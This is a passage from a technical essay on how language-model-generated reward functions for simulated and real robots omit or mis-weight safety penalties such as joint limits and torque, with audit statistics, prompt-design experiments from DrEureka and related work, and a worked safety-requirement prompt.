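$$-\bigl\lvert\, \lVert v\rVert - v_t \,\bigr\rvert$$

so the language model could set a low target speed $v_t$. But a target is not a limit. With a target of 1 metre per second, the robot loses as much for moving at 0.5 as for moving at 1.5, whereas a speed limit would cost nothing at 0.5. The terms in the original menus by Yu and colleagues have the same property.

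The term for moving two things apart could keep a hand away from a fragile object, but it adds the distance between them to the reward, so the hand gains as much by moving from one metre away to two as by moving from contact to one metre. All terms have equal weight in this version, so the model can't reduce the effect. The model can also only name things on a fixed list. For the task of opening a pen, the list has 14 entries: two palms, ten fingers, the pen and its cap. A glass beside the pen isn't on the list, so no reward can refer to it.

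The prompts that Ma and colleagues wrote for this version also discourage additions. The model may assume that the hands are "capable of doing anything", and its plan should contain no details beyond the template. When it turns the plan into code, it need not add actions that the plan leaves out, "such as stopping the robot". These rules make sense as a way to keep the output short and valid, but they also make the model unlikely to add a safety requirement that the user forgot.

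### Two causes visible in the prompt

For free-form code, an engineer can often tell from the prompt whether a term is missing because the prompt provided the necessary variable but left out the requirement, or because the variable wasn't available. Rewording the prompt may fix the first problem but cannot fix the second.

Eureka does not allow new inputs, so a model with no force reading in its prompt can at best penalise a substitute for contact force, such as the size of the command. The humanoid's observation code shows both causes, and the table compares it with the two humanoid rewards counted earlier.

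| Requirement | Variable in the prompt | In the two rewards | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint limits | `dof_limits_lower`, `dof_limits_upper` | neither | not mentioned |
| Joint speed | `dof_vel` | neither | not mentioned |
| Joint force | `dof_force` | neither | not mentioned |
| Contact force | `sensor_force_torques` | neither | not mentioned |
| Smoothness | current `actions` only | neither | not exposed |

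A smoothness penalty needs the previous command, which the humanoid's code does not contain. The reward function receives only one time step at a time, so it cannot compute the change between commands. The Go1's environment provides `last_actions`, and the Go1's reward has a smoothness term. The available variables, rather than the model's judgement, may explain such differences.

One of the humanoid rewards includes a term labeled an energy penalty in the comments, but it measures the size of the commands. The model could have computed mechanical power instead, since the prompt contained the joint forces and speeds.

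The Go1 provides more direct evidence that leaving a safety requirement out of the prompt affects the reward code. When Ma and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid the joint limits, its final reward read them from `dof_pos_limits`. That variable had already been available to the code, and the request was the only change. This comparison covers just one pair of rewards, each the best from its search, so chance may have played some part.

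The names of the inputs may be a third influence, judging by the humanoid reward with the joint-limit penalty. Its arguments include `energy_cost_scale`, `death_cost` and `joints_at_limit_cost_scale`, and the last name is itself close to a safety instruction. None of the three appears in the trimmed humanoid code that Eureka normally uses, so GPT-4 had probably seen more of the environment than usual.

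Eureka's script trims the environment code, mainly to save money and fit the context limits of 2023. This trimming makes unexposed variables more likely. For example, a simulator may calculate contact forces internally, but the script cuts them out if the policy doesn't observe them. Current models can read far longer prompts, so there is less reason to trim.

A variable can also be available to the reward function but hard to locate. In another humanoid simulation, built on the MuJoCo physics engine, the reward function receives a single array of 376 numbers. A comment describes the first 45 individually and the rest only as blocks of a given size. To penalise contact force, the model must add up the sizes of the preceding blocks to find that the forces start at position 292. Named variables would be safer, given that the other humanoid code miscounted a simpler array.

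### How often terms go missing

Nobody seems to have measured how often generated rewards omit an applicable safety requirement, across systems or across models. The published examples can't show how often this happens, partly because researchers selected them and partly because most are the best candidates found by a search.

If the winning reward function in a Eureka search has no torque penalty, that function alone doesn't show why. GPT-4 may never have written one, or it may have included one in dozens of candidates that lost to others whose policies worked the motors harder.

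The rewards written in response to human comments avoid this problem because the model wrote one function per round and nobody chose among alternatives. But they all come from one conversation about one robot, so they count as a single observation. The two GPT-4o rewards also involved no selection, but two functions are too few to support an estimate.

Newer models may well add sensible penalties more often, but the best recent comparison doesn't settle whether they do. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) compares Eureka, Text2Reward, Language to Rewards and three other methods, including its own, on seven simulated walking and running tasks. All six methods used Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so differences between language models don't complicate the results as they do in older comparisons. The main results are task scores and ratings from a model that watches videos of the robot. The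 task score for trotting and pacing multiplies survival, speed tracking, foot coordination and smoothness, so it penalizes jerky motion but not resting a joint against its limit.

Those results also suggest that video can't reliably replace reading the code. For a trotting Unitree Go2, another small four-legged robot, the video model rated the policy from Language to Rewards 4.61 out of 5 and the one from Eureka 4.67. Their task scores, computed from simulator data, were 9.8% and 79.6%. If the video model misses a gap that large in task performance, it's unlikely to be reliable on joint torque.

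### Auditing a sample of rewards

An engineer approving one reward only needs to check the code against the list of safety terms. Statistics matter when evaluating a prompt or a model, for example to decide whether a team can use it to write rewards for a hundred skills without reading every one.

The audit starts by saving the exact prompt, the model version, the sampling settings and every response, including code that crashes, because that code still shows what the model wrote. Most reward-generation systems don't need the losing candidates once they have picked a winner, but the text takes little space to store. Sadikoglu and colleagues' system already keeps each reward program with its training results and keeps failed attempts, which is roughly the record an auditor would want.

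Only the candidates from Eureka's first iteration are independent of one another. Later candidates are revisions of a winner, so if the winner lacks a joint-limit term, most of its revisions probably will too. Counting them as separate observations would make the result look far more certain than it is. Eureka's five restarts provide 80 independent first proposals for a task, and an engineer can generate as many without training any policies.

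Comparing the first proposals with the final winners helps distinguish whether the search dropped the safety penalty or the model rarely wrote it in the first place, which published rewards alone can't show. If 60 of 80 first proposals penalise torque and none of the five winners does, the search probably dropped the penalty. The prompt or the model is the more likely cause if only two of the 80 include it.

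Before anyone reads the code, the auditor should decide whether each requirement applies to the task and whether the prompt exposes the variable needed to express it. The auditor should separately count requirements that the model had no means of expressing, to avoid attributing a gap in the environment to the model.

Two people then read every function independently, without seeing its task score, and code each requirement as absent, working, or present but ineffective. The last code is for cases like the penalty that covers 20 of 42 limits. The readers should agree in advance on what counts as a joint-limit term, so that they don't disagree about, say, a penalty for leaving the starting pose.

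Raw agreement between readers can be misleading when a term is rare. Suppose two readers check 80 functions for a joint-limit term. Both find none in 76 of them, and each reader finds the term in two functions where the other does not. They agree 95% of the time but never agree that a function has the term. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about −0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The readers should report such a measure with the counts, discuss the disputed functions and run the mechanical test on them.

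Each count also needs an interval, because small samples leave a lot of room. Suppose that 16 sampled rewards all contain a working joint-limit term. If the model omits the term with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no omissions in 16 independent samples is $(1-p)^{16}$. The largest $p$ that still gives this clean result at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/16} \approx 0.17$$

If none of 16 generated samples omits the safety term, the true omission rate could still be as high as about 17% (one-sided 95% upper bound). A team that relied on that result and generated rewards for a hundred similar skills could end up with about 17 that lack the term.

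The 95% upper bound on the omission rate falls slowly as samples are added. It takes 59 samples with no omissions to get the bound below 5%, and 299 to get it below 1%. Zero omissions in 80 samples gives a bound of 3.7%. When some samples do have omissions, the range is wide. For example, 3 omissions in 16 samples is a rate of 19%, with a two-sided 95% interval from 4% to 46%.

These intervals apply only to the prompt, model and task that produced the samples. Eighty rewards for opening a cabinet don't show how the same model writes rewards for a humanoid, where the inputs have different names and different hazards matter. An auditor who wants a more general answer should review samples from many tasks and report each task separately. The auditor also has to draw new samples when the provider updates the model.

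## Writing safety requirements into the prompt

When an audit shows that a prompt tends to produce rewards without a joint-limit term, the easiest fix is to ask for one in the prompt. The main evidence that this helps comes from DrEureka, in which Ma and colleagues ran a reward search with and without a safety instruction, then tested the resulting policies on a real robot.

They also discuss a more obvious repair, letting Eureka write the reward and then adding safety terms by hand. In their view, the drawbacks are that someone has to define each term, and that a term added late may outweigh the rest of the reward or interact badly with it. They hypothesized that GPT-4 would balance the terms better if it knew the safety requirements while writing the whole function. This is plausible but untested, because their published ablations don't include a reward with safety terms added afterwards.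 A person still has to decide which requirements to put in the instruction, so it mainly saves the work of writing formulas and choosing weights.

### The test on the Go1

GPT-4 wrote the three-term reward for the Go1 from the task-only prompt, which specified a run at exactly 2.0 metres per second. The other prompt added three sentences stating that the policy would run on a real robot and should be steady and stable, with a minimal "action rate". They also stated that the torso should stay level and near a height of 0.34, and that the legs should move smoothly and avoid the joint limits.

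| Prompt | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1.83 ± 0.05 | 0.0 |
| Task and safety instruction | 1.70 ± 0.11 | 1.21 ± 0.39 |

With the safety instruction in the prompt, the robot was 0.13 metres per second slower in simulation, a drop of about 7%. The faster policy, produced without the instruction, had learned a strange gait in which three feet and the hip dragged along the ground. On the real robot, it fell on its face at the starting line. Neither policy used domain randomization, so that cannot explain the difference.

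A safety instruction alone did not guarantee a working robot. With the instruction, the robot covered an average of 4.17 metres of a 5-metre track, so at least some runs still ended early. For policies trained with the same reward, DrEureka's domain randomization settings raised the average speed to 1.66 metres per second, while poorly informed settings reduced it to less than 0.1.

### From prompt to code

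The final reward from the prompt with the safety instruction is a product of five factors:

$$R = e^{-\lvert v_x - 2\rvert} \cdot e^{-5\lvert p_z - 0.34\rvert} \cdot e^{-5\lVert g - g_0\rVert} \cdot L \cdot e^{-0.1\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert}$$

Here $g$ is the direction of gravity relative to the torso, and $g_0$ is its value when the torso is level. $L$ is 1 while every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise.

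GPT-4 followed the prompt's wording closely. The prompt asks for the torso's orientation to be "perpendicular to gravity", a slightly odd phrase that GPT-4 repeated in a code comment. The line below the comment correctly checks whether gravity points straight down through the torso. GPT-4 implemented "minimal action rate" as the difference between the current command and the previous one. It wrote no separate term for the requested smooth leg movement, so the action-rate factor has to cover both requests.

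The reward has no term for torque, joint acceleration or collisions, and the instruction doesn't include them. The human-written reward for the same robot penalises all three, so the simulator can compute them, although the environment code in the prompt may not have exposed them all.

Ma and colleagues wrote similar instructions for two other tasks, turning a cube with the LEAP hand and balancing the Go1 on a yoga ball. The table compares all three prompts with the final rewards.

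| Task | Wording in the prompt | Result in the final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go1: run | torso near 0.34 | height term |
| | torso level | orientation term |
| | minimal action rate, smooth legs | one smoothness term |
| | avoid joint limits | joint-limit term |
| | no mention of torque, joint acceleration or collisions | no terms |
| Hand: turn a cube | cube has near-zero linear speed | speed penalty |
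| | cube should not fall | fall penalty |
| | fingers stay near their starting pose | pose penalty |
| | policy "smooth and steady" | no smoothness term |
| | about 0.25 rad/s, but faster is acceptable | reward grows more slowly above 0.25 |
| | no mention of torque or work | no terms |
| Go1: balance on a ball | penalise jittery actions | smoothness penalty |
| | penalise fast actions | penalty on large commands |
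| | penalise unsafe or infeasible actions | no separate term |
| | suggested weight for torque, if used | no torque term |
| | no mention of joint limits or collisions | no terms |

In these three cases, the reward code mostly included terms for requirements that the prompt stated specifically and mostly lacked terms for those it left out. An engineer would expect this pattern, but the evidence comes from three rewards, each the best found in a search.

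The hand's missing smoothness term is the clearest exception. The wording may be one reason. "Minimal action rate" refers to a quantity that code can compute, while "smooth and steady" describes the policy as a whole. GPT-4 may have treated the penalty on the cube's linear speed as sufficient, since its code comment describes this penalty as keeping the cube steady. A missing variable may be another reason. The generated function takes no current or previous commands as input, and if the prompt didn't expose them, GPT-4 could not have written the term.

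The cube prompt also shows how an exception can undo a limit. It contains a request, "for safety", that the cube turn at around 0.25 radians per second, then permission to turn it faster. Ma and colleagues explain that they chose this number because the simulator produced extreme readings of turning speed, so it did not reflect what the hand could withstand. The human-written reward caps the turning term at that speed, but in GPT-4's version the term keeps growing, from 0.25 at that speed towards 1.25 at very high speeds. The best policy turned the cube 9.39 radians in 20 seconds on the real hand, an average of 0.47 radians per second. That was a good result for the task, but an engineer who needs a real speed limit should state it without an exception.

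The safety wording for the ball was much more general. GPT-4 was told to put safety, robustness and feasibility ahead of performance and to penalize unsafe or infeasible actions. It was also told to keep the weights of those penalties small, which works against putting safety first. Neither instruction mentions a specific joint, force or limit. The only specific hazard mentioned was motors burning out because of "jittery or fast actions", and both penalties in the final reward concern actions.

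The suggested torque weight, 0.00001, was not much help because the prompt didn't specify whether to square the torque. If twelve joints each exert 20 newton-metres, the penalty is 0.0024 with plain torques and 0.048 with squared ones. The weight also doesn't show how much torque is too much. And because the suggestion began with "if you choose to", leaving torque out did not go against the prompt.

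Revision can sometimes strengthen a safety term, as in a published log from the ball task. GPT-4 first gave the smoothness penalty a weight of 0.1 and then raised it to 0.5, and the weight in the final reward is 1.0. By the end of training, the average change of command per time step was about 3.0 with the first reward and 1.8 with the second, in the controller's own units (calculated by dividing the logged penalty by its weight and by the episode length). GPT-4 had also changed the height term, and the robot stayed on the ball much longer, so the heavier penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

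### Other explanations for the result

The most serious weakness of the Go1 comparison is that the safety instruction also described how to run. A robot that keeps its torso level and 0.34 metres above the ground is unlikely to drag its hip. If the torso sinks to 0.20 metres, the height factor alone halves the reward. The target height may have prevented the failed gait, with no contribution from the request to avoid joint limits.

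Smoothness is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4 had already penalised abrupt commands without the instruction, and more strongly. For a command change of size 1, the smoothness factor in the later version reduces the reward by only about 10%. The earlier reward also penalised torso rotation, which the later one does not. Naming some requirements may lead a model to leave out others it would have added by itself, or the omission may be chance.

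Chance is hard to rule out because the comparison uses only one final reward per prompt. Ma and colleagues trained policies with three random seeds, which shows how much training varies for a given reward but not how much the reward would vary if they repeated the search. A second search without the instruction might have found a reward that keeps the hip off the ground.

The test measured speed, which is little evidence about most of the hazards on a safety list. With the same human-designed domain randomization, the robot's average real speed was 1.35 metres per second with GPT-4's reward and 1.32 with the twelve-term human-written reward. A 5-metre run at this speed takes about four seconds, which is too short for most motors to overheat, so it would probably not show the benefit of the extra hardware penalties in the human-written reward.

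Better measurements were possible. Ma and colleagues recorded hip torques on the real Go1 to compare two ways of choosing the domain randomization, and found lower torques with DrEureka's settings. They did not report torques for the comparison of prompts with and without the safety instruction. The policy that fell at the starting line would have given very little data on the real robot, but they could have recorded torques, joint-limit violations and contact forces for both policies in simulation.

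The reward from the task-only prompt was also never tested with domain randomization, only without it. Varying the friction might have made the dragging gait fail during training, forcing the robot to learn a different one. The result therefore supports using an instruction like this one when nothing else discourages a bad gait, but it can't show how much the safety wording contributed.

### A cleaner experiment

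A better test would change one part of the prompt at a time, keeping the language model, environment code, task score and number of candidates the same. Six prompts would separate the explanations that DrEureka's comparison combines:

| Prompt | Text added to the task |
|---|---|
| Task only | nothing |
| Posture | target height and a level torso |
| Deployment | posture, plus a statement that the policy will run on a real robot |
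| General | deployment, plus a request for safe, smooth and hardware-friendly behaviour |
| Named | deployment, plus a list of safety requirements without numbers |
| Numerical | deployment, plus the same list with variables, limits and units |

If the posture prompt is enough to get the real robot running, DrEureka's result is stronger evidence about describing the task than about safety. If the general prompt works as well as the numerical one, engineers can avoid a lot of work with data sheets. The general prompt seems unlikely to work as well for a limit such as 15 newtons on a fragile object, because a model can't infer that number from the environment code, but it may well do so for smoothness.

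In the first stage, which needs no robot or training, an experimenter can generate rewards from each prompt and count those with a working term for each requirement. If the general prompt produces a torque term half the time and the named prompt does so 80% of the time, detecting the difference at 5% significance and 80% power takes about 39 independent rewards per prompt. Eureka's 16 first proposals would be too few, but the 80 from five restarts would be enough.

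A second version would start from the full list and remove one requirement at a time. If the joint-limit term disappears only when the prompt doesn't mention joint limits, the prompt's wording is responsible. This version would also show whether a longer list makes the model neglect some entries, since removing one requirement could make the terms for the others appear more often.

To find out whether the safety terms change behaviour, the experimenter has to train policies from several independent searches per prompt and measure how often each policy exceeds the stated limits, because counting the terms can't establish this. The test should cover more than one robot, since a requirement that is easy to express for a four-legged robot may need a variable that isn't available for a robot hand. Hardware tests can come last, using only the policies that stay within the limits in simulation.

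### Feedback from people who watch the robot

An engineer can also add a requirement after seeing the trained robot do something wrong. The person who commented on Eureka's running humanoid did this, deliberately using everyday language.

The first policy moved in forward squat jumps. The second alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, and the third hopped on one foot. The comment on each policy described the fault and asked for upright or forward running, and GPT-4 added reward terms for posture and leg movement. The fourth comment was about the torso penalty that GPT-4 had dropped during revision.

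Ma and colleagues showed 20 students, none of whom had taken part in the research, videos of the best ordinary Eureka policy and a policy trained with human comments, in random order. Fifteen preferred the policy trained with human comments, although it scored about 26% lower on forward speed (5.58 against 7.53).

With 20 raters, the 95% interval for the share who prefer the commented policy runs from 51% to 91%, so it only just excludes an even split. More raters would narrow that interval, but they would still be judging the same two policies. The result shows that this humanoid's gait looked better to most viewers, but not how reliably human comments produce a better gait.

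The experiment provides even less evidence about hazards that viewers can't see. All four comments concern posture or gait. GPT-4 wrote the penalties for energy use and joint limits before anyone commented. Nobody requested less torque or a gentler landing, so the experiment didn't test how well GPT-4 handles such requests.

Requirements added one at a time can get lost in later revisions, as the penalty did. GPT-4's last reply includes "duck walk", a phrase from the person's second comment, so that comment was evidently still part of the conversation, but GPT-4 dropped the penalty anyway while fixing the hopping. Keeping a requirement in the conversation is apparently not enough to keep it in the code, so the engineer needs to check the full list again after each revision.

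### Later work

*ICPL*, by Yu, Tan and colleagues, takes human feedback further. A language model writes a set of reward functions, people give feedback on videos of the resulting policies, and that feedback goes into the prompt with a request for better rewards. This could require less expertise than writing a safety instruction. One test of the method uses a program in place of the person to provide preferences. Such a test can show whether the method learns efficiently from preferences, but if the program scores only task performance, its feedback will miss safety problems such as a hot motor.

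In more recent work, Sadikoglu and colleagues use an example similar to the failed gait from DrEureka to explain why task rewards go wrong. They describe a four-legged robot that should trot but pulls itself along with its front legs while its hind legs drag, and still earns a high reward for moving forward. They compare six methods, giving each the same short task descriptions, such as "Walk forward with a trot gait." The comparison is useful for choosing a method, but none of its four research questions concerns the effect of different instructions.

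Their own method does add text to the prompt automatically. Before any reward code is written, a language model expands the short task into a longer specification that lists relevant physical signals and likely failures. This could add a torque or joint-limit requirement that the user forgot. It could also list many ways the gait can fail but omit hardware limits, because the user mentioned only trotting. An engineer who uses such a step should compare the expanded specification with the safety list, which takes much less time than reading the code of every candidate.

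These results don't show whether a general instruction is enough for a 2026 model or whether it needs numerical limits. Either way, the engineer can check the generated code against a list of numerical limits, whereas a request for "safe" behaviour doesn't define what would count as an omission.

### A worked prompt

Another Eureka experiment suggests that engineers can supply the variables and limits and let the model write the formulas. Ma and colleagues started Eureka's search from human-written rewards on several two-handed tasks. The resulting rewards outperformed both the human-written ones and those Eureka produced alone, even where the original reward was poor. The researchers suggest this is because people generally know which variables matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. The experiment measured task success, so applying the result to safety is an extrapolation,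 though a sensible one.

The example prompt below is for an arm that fetches a cup from behind a glass. It is untested, and its variable names and numbers are invented. Limits for a real arm would come from its data sheet, from trials and from the objects on the table.

```text
TASK
Grasp the cup and lift it 0.10 m. The glass stands between
the arm and the cup.

SAFETY REQUIREMENTS
Write one penalty for each entry. It must be zero within the
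limit and grow with the size of the violation.

joint_range:   joint_pos must stay at least 0.05 rad inside
               joint_pos_limits
joint_speed:   abs(joint_vel) at most 1.0 rad/s
torque_peak:   abs(joint_torque) at most 30 N m
torque_heat:   joint_torque_rms at most 12 N m
grip_force:    finger_force at most 15 N
arm_contact:   arm_contact_force at most 0 N (fingers excluded)
glass_shift:   distance from glass_pos to glass_start_pos
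               at most 0.01 m
glass_tilt:    glass_tilt at most 0.10 rad
command_step:  abs(action - last_action) at most 0.02 rad
               per time step

RULES
1. Use only variables that appear in the environment code.
2. If a variable is missing, do not substitute another one.
   Write MISSING and the name of the requirement.
3. Return every violation separately, in its physical unit and
   before weighting, under the name given above.
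4. Define each weight as a named constant at the top.
5. Keep every requirement in later revisions. A penalty that
   stays at zero may mean that the robot respects the limit. Do
   not remove or weaken it for that reason.
```

The variable names in a safety requirement have to match the environment code, and the units have to match the values in that code. Eureka's humanoid environment multiplies joint speeds and forces by scaling factors before adding them to the observations. If such a factor were 0.01, a torque of 40 newton-metres would appear as 0.4, and a penalty that starts at 30 would never apply. DrEureka's prompt gave the torso height as 0.34 with no unit. This caused no trouble because the simulator uses metres, but omitting the unit for an angle could easily cause confusion between degrees and radians.

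Two entries, `joint_torque_rms` and `last_action`, depend on earlier time steps, so the environment has to keep a record of them. `joint_torque_rms` is a running root-mean-square of the torque that tracks heating.

The second rule prevents a penalty on large commands from being mistaken for a contact-force term. The third lets engineers compare training logs with the original limits. A reading of 6 newtons above the grip limit is easier to interpret than a weighted total of −0.4.

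The last rule counteracts Eureka's standard advice on components that barely change. Eureka keeps the initial prompt in every iteration, so this rule and the list stay in context throughout the search. The prompt alone may not be enough, as GPT-4's lost torso penalty suggests. A short script can check that every name on the list still appears among the returned components, and the mechanical test can check that the total reward responds to each violation.

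The list leaves out speed near people because the simulated scene contains no person, and a made-up distance variable would not protect anyone. For each requirement marked MISSING, the engineer has to extend the environment or find protection outside the reward before the policy runs on the arm.

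## Checking whether a penalty has the right weight and form

The worked prompt for the cup and glass sets the limits but lets the language model choose the weights. A weight can be wrong by a factor of a thousand without the code looking odd. However, an engineer can find many errors in weight or form with arithmetic before training.

### The break-even rule

A penalty changes behaviour only if it costs more over the whole episode than the violation gains in task reward. For a reward that adds its terms together, the condition is

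$$\lambda\,(C_{fast} - C_{safe}) > R_{fast} - R_{safe}$$

where $R$ is the total task reward, $C$ is the total violation and $\lambda$ is the weight. The break-even weight makes the two sides equal. For the arm that could earn 80 with ten violations or 70 with none, it is 1.

In the human-written reward for the Go1, each time step in collision subtracts 0.02, which cancels the most that the forward-speed term can add in a time step. A gait with collisions can still score higher than a clean one. Suppose the robot can run cleanly at 1.8 metres per second, or reach its target of 2.0 with a gait that sometimes knocks a knee on the ground. The speed term adds 0.0170 per time step at 1.8 and 0.0200 at 2.0. The faster gait gains about 0.003 per time step, so it scores higher as long as fewer than 15% of its time steps involve a collision. If the only clean gait ran at 1.0 metre per second, the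 faster gait would score higher even with collisions in 98% of its time steps. The other reward terms would shift these figures somewhat.

A fixed penalty can also become trivial as the task reward grows. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, published a generated reward for the running humanoid that amounts to

$$R = \left(e^{v} - 10\cdot[\text{torso below } 0.8]\right)\Delta t$$

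where $v$ is the forward speed, $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step and the bracket is 1 when the torso is too low. At 1 metre per second, stooping has to make the robot about 1.5 metres per second faster to be worth the penalty. At 5 metres per second, a gain of 0.07 is enough. If the simulator ends the episode when the torso drops that low, the lost future reward is a much stronger deterrent than the penalty. The code also leaves the fall penalty out of the components it returns, so the training log would not show it.

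The timing of a penalty also affects its weight, because training usually discounts later rewards. A reward $k$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^k$ of its value. Yang and colleagues list $\gamma$ values of 0.99, 0.96 and 0.85 for one training algorithm on three benchmarks. If an arm nudges a glass that hits the floor 20 steps later, then at the time of the nudge the penalty for the breakage counts for 82% of its value with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 4% with $\gamma = 0.85$.

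The hard part of the calculation is estimating how much task reward a policy gains from a violation. Two training runs provide a rough estimate, one with the penalty's weight at zero and one with a weight high enough to keep the policy within the limit. Dividing the difference in task reward by the difference in total violation gives a break-even weight. This weight is approximate because a policy can settle between these two behaviors, breaking the limit only where the gain is largest. The task reward has to come from the task terms of the reward function, since the policy never trains on the separate task score.

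### A penalty that shrinks with the violation

Eureka's penalty on a spinning object falls as the speed rises above 0.5. The table compares the size of this penalty per time step with two alternatives that have the same weight of 0.2.

| Speed $\omega$ | Published: $0.2\,e^{-5(\omega-0.5)}$ | Bounded: $0.2\,(1-e^{-5(\omega-0.5)})$ | Linear: $0.2\,(\omega-0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
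| 1.0 | 0.016 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 2.0 | 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A policy that turns the object at 0.6 can avoid most of the penalty by slowing to 0.5 or speeding up to 1.0. The task terms in this function total at most 0.8 per step, so the 0.1 the policy recovers is a noticeable incentive. Because the hand has to rotate the object to a target orientation, speeding up may well be easier than slowing down.

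The mistake probably comes from a common pattern in reward code. Ma and colleagues published a DrEureka prompt that suggests functions such as `torch.exp` for keeping a term within a fixed range. Generated rewards often use $e^{-k \cdot error}$, which is highest when the error is zero. This is right for a reward, but subtracting it produces a penalty that is also highest when the error is zero, so an engineer should double-check any subtracted term of this form. The bounded version in the table keeps the fixed range and correctly rises with speed, but above about 1.5, more speed adds almost nothing to the penalty. The linear version is better when the damage keeps growing with speed.

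### A limit that multiplies the reward

The reward GPT-4 wrote for the Go1 multiplies its terms, and the joint-limit factor is 0 whenever any joint is out of range. The reward for that step is therefore 0 whether the joint exceeds its limit by 0.001 radians or by 0.3 radians.

The break-even rule gives a mixed result for this penalty, although it looks stricter than the human-written one, which subtracts 0.2 for each radian of excess. Suppose again that breaking the limit lets the robot run at 2.0 metres per second instead of 1.8. With every other factor at 1, GPT-4's reward per step is 0.82 at 1.8 metres per second and 1 at 2.0. The faster gait scores higher if it breaks a limit on fewer than 18% of its steps.

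| Excess on one joint (radians) | Share of steps that can break the limit: added penalty | Share of steps that can break the limit: multiplied reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 30% | 18% |
| 0.10 | 15% | 18% |
| 0.30 | 5% | 18% |

GPT-4's version, which multiplies, is stricter when a joint exceeds its limit by less than about 0.08 radians and more lenient when the excess is larger. If the simulator stops each joint close to its limit, large excesses never occur, so GPT-4's version is stricter in practice.

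Once a joint is out of range, the multiplied form also gives the robot no reward for reducing the excess unless the joint gets all the way back, and none for keeping its torso level in the meantime. The reward lost to a violation also depends on how well the robot is doing. It is 1 per step at the target speed but only 0.14 for a robot standing upright and still, so the penalty is small early in training.

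All of GPT-4's factors here are positive or zero. If a later revision put an ordinary subtracted penalty inside the product, the product could become negative. Breaking a joint limit would then raise the reward to zero.

### Constants that do nothing

The final DrEureka reward for turning a cube begins with a block of constants, which includes these two lines:

```python
max_ang_vel_reward = 2.5
angular_velocity_penalty_coefficient = -2.5
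```

The cap on the reward for turning speed and the penalty for turning too fast have no effect in this block, though a reader who skims it would think they do. No later line uses the penalty coefficient. The code applies the cap of 2.5, but the formula for the turning reward approaches 1.25 at very high speeds, so the cap never changes the reward. A standard code checker reports the unused coefficient but not the useless cap, which someone can find only by calculating the largest possible turning reward.

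The penalty for dropping the cube does take effect, subtracting 5 at each time step the cube is below a set height. At the best policy's average speed on the real hand, 0.47 radians per second, the turning term gives about 0.45 per step, so one step of this penalty cancels about 11 steps of turning. In the human-written reward, a penalty of 10 cancels 32 steps of turning at the maximum rate. The height variable is called `reset_z_threshold`, which suggests that a drop also ends the episode. If so, the lost turning time may matter more than either penalty.

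### Units and scale

A penalty weight converts a physical quantity into reward, so its size depends on the quantity's units and is a poor measure of the penalty's strength. The next table applies the Go1's human-written weights to invented but plausible readings.

| Penalty | Weight | Example reading in one time step | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint limit | 0.2 | one joint 0.05 radians over | 0.010 |
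| Torque | 0.000002 | all 12 joints at 20 newton-metres | 0.0096 |
| Joint acceleration | 0.000000005 | all 12 joints at 400 radians per second squared | 0.0096 |
| Action rate | 0.0002 | all 12 commands change by 0.5 | 0.0006 |

The joint limit and joint acceleration weights differ by a factor of 40 million, yet the two penalties reduce the reward by about the same amount in this example.

Raw torque needs a small weight mainly because the penalty usually squares it. Twelve joints, each at 20 newton-metres, give a sum of squares of 4,800. If the task reward is about 1 per step and the penalty for this much torque should be a tenth of that, the weight has to be 0.1/4,800, or about 0.00002. The suggested weight in the prompt for balancing on a ball was near 0.00001 because the simulator's torque readings are large.

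The same penalty weight can have different effects in different rewards. GPT-4's reward for the ball is at most about 3.5 per step. In this example, a squared-torque penalty with the suggested weight would have subtracted 1.4% of that. The human-written running reward has a torque weight one-fifth as large, but its penalty subtracts 48% of the maximum forward-speed reward.

Training logs can correct a wrong guess about scale. In a log that Yang and colleagues published, a reward for turning an object penalises the average squared command with a weight of 0.01. The logged penalty reaches 0.29, half the size of the orientation reward, so the average squared command must have reached about 29. If commands had stayed between −1 and 1, the penalty would have been at most 0.01, which is negligible.

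Another candidate in the same log has a joint-speed penalty that averages 91, about 1,300 times its orientation reward. The log doesn't include the penalty's weight in the total. But the penalty rises by more than half during training, and training would normally reduce a penalty that dominated the total. An engineer who sees this should check whether the total multiplies the penalty by a tiny number, or adds it instead of subtracting it.

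### Averages and peaks

The right form of a penalty also depends on how the damage happens. Suppose a gripper presses on a glass with 2 newtons for 100 steps, or hits it with 200 newtons for one step. A penalty proportional to force adds up to the same total in both cases. Squaring the force makes the total penalty for the single blow 100 times as large. If the glass breaks at 100 newtons, a penalty only on force above 50 newtons is better still, because gentle contact is then not penalized.

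Averaging over joints also hides large changes in a single joint. GPT-4's smoothness penalty for the ball averages the change in command across the twelve joints. It therefore penalizes a jolt of 1.2 in one joint as much as a change of 0.1 in all twelve, although the jolt is more likely to damage a gear. If it squared the changes, as the human-written reward does, it would penalize the jolt 12 times as much as the smaller changes combined. Ma and colleagues left out the averaging when they rewrote GPT-4's code as a formula, so the formula alone would give the wrong scale for this penalty.

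The statistics in reward reflection have a similar problem. For each component, they include values at ten checkpoints and the maximum, mean and minimum over training. The maximum is the highest logged value, so it doesn't show the worst single time step. For a penalty, which is negative, this is the mildest value. In the log from the ball task, the maximum for the smoothness penalty is −1.30, from a policy that fell off after about 11 steps.

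The logged values in that run are also totals per episode. The smoothness penalty grew 55-fold between the first and last checkpoints, mostly because the robot stayed on the ball longer. Per time step, it grew about 2.7-fold. To catch peaks, an engineer has to log the largest violation in each episode separately, in physical units.

### Penalties that teach the robot to stand still

A walking robot can avoid most penalties on movement by standing still. In the Go1 example, the penalties for torque, acceleration and action rate add up to 0.0198 per step, almost as much as the reward for perfect forward running. Standing takes some torque too, but if an engineer doubled all three weights, standing could easily earn a higher total reward than running.

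The danger is greatest early in training, because the human-written speed term is close to zero when the robot is far below its target speed. With a target of 2.0 metres per second, a robot that has learned to move at 0.5 receives only 0.0000025 per step for it, and almost any penalty on movement outweighs that. The human-designed training avoids this by starting with low target speeds and raising them gradually. GPT-4's speed factor gives 0.14 at a standstill and 0.22 at 0.5 metres per second, so even a small improvement noticeably increases the reward.

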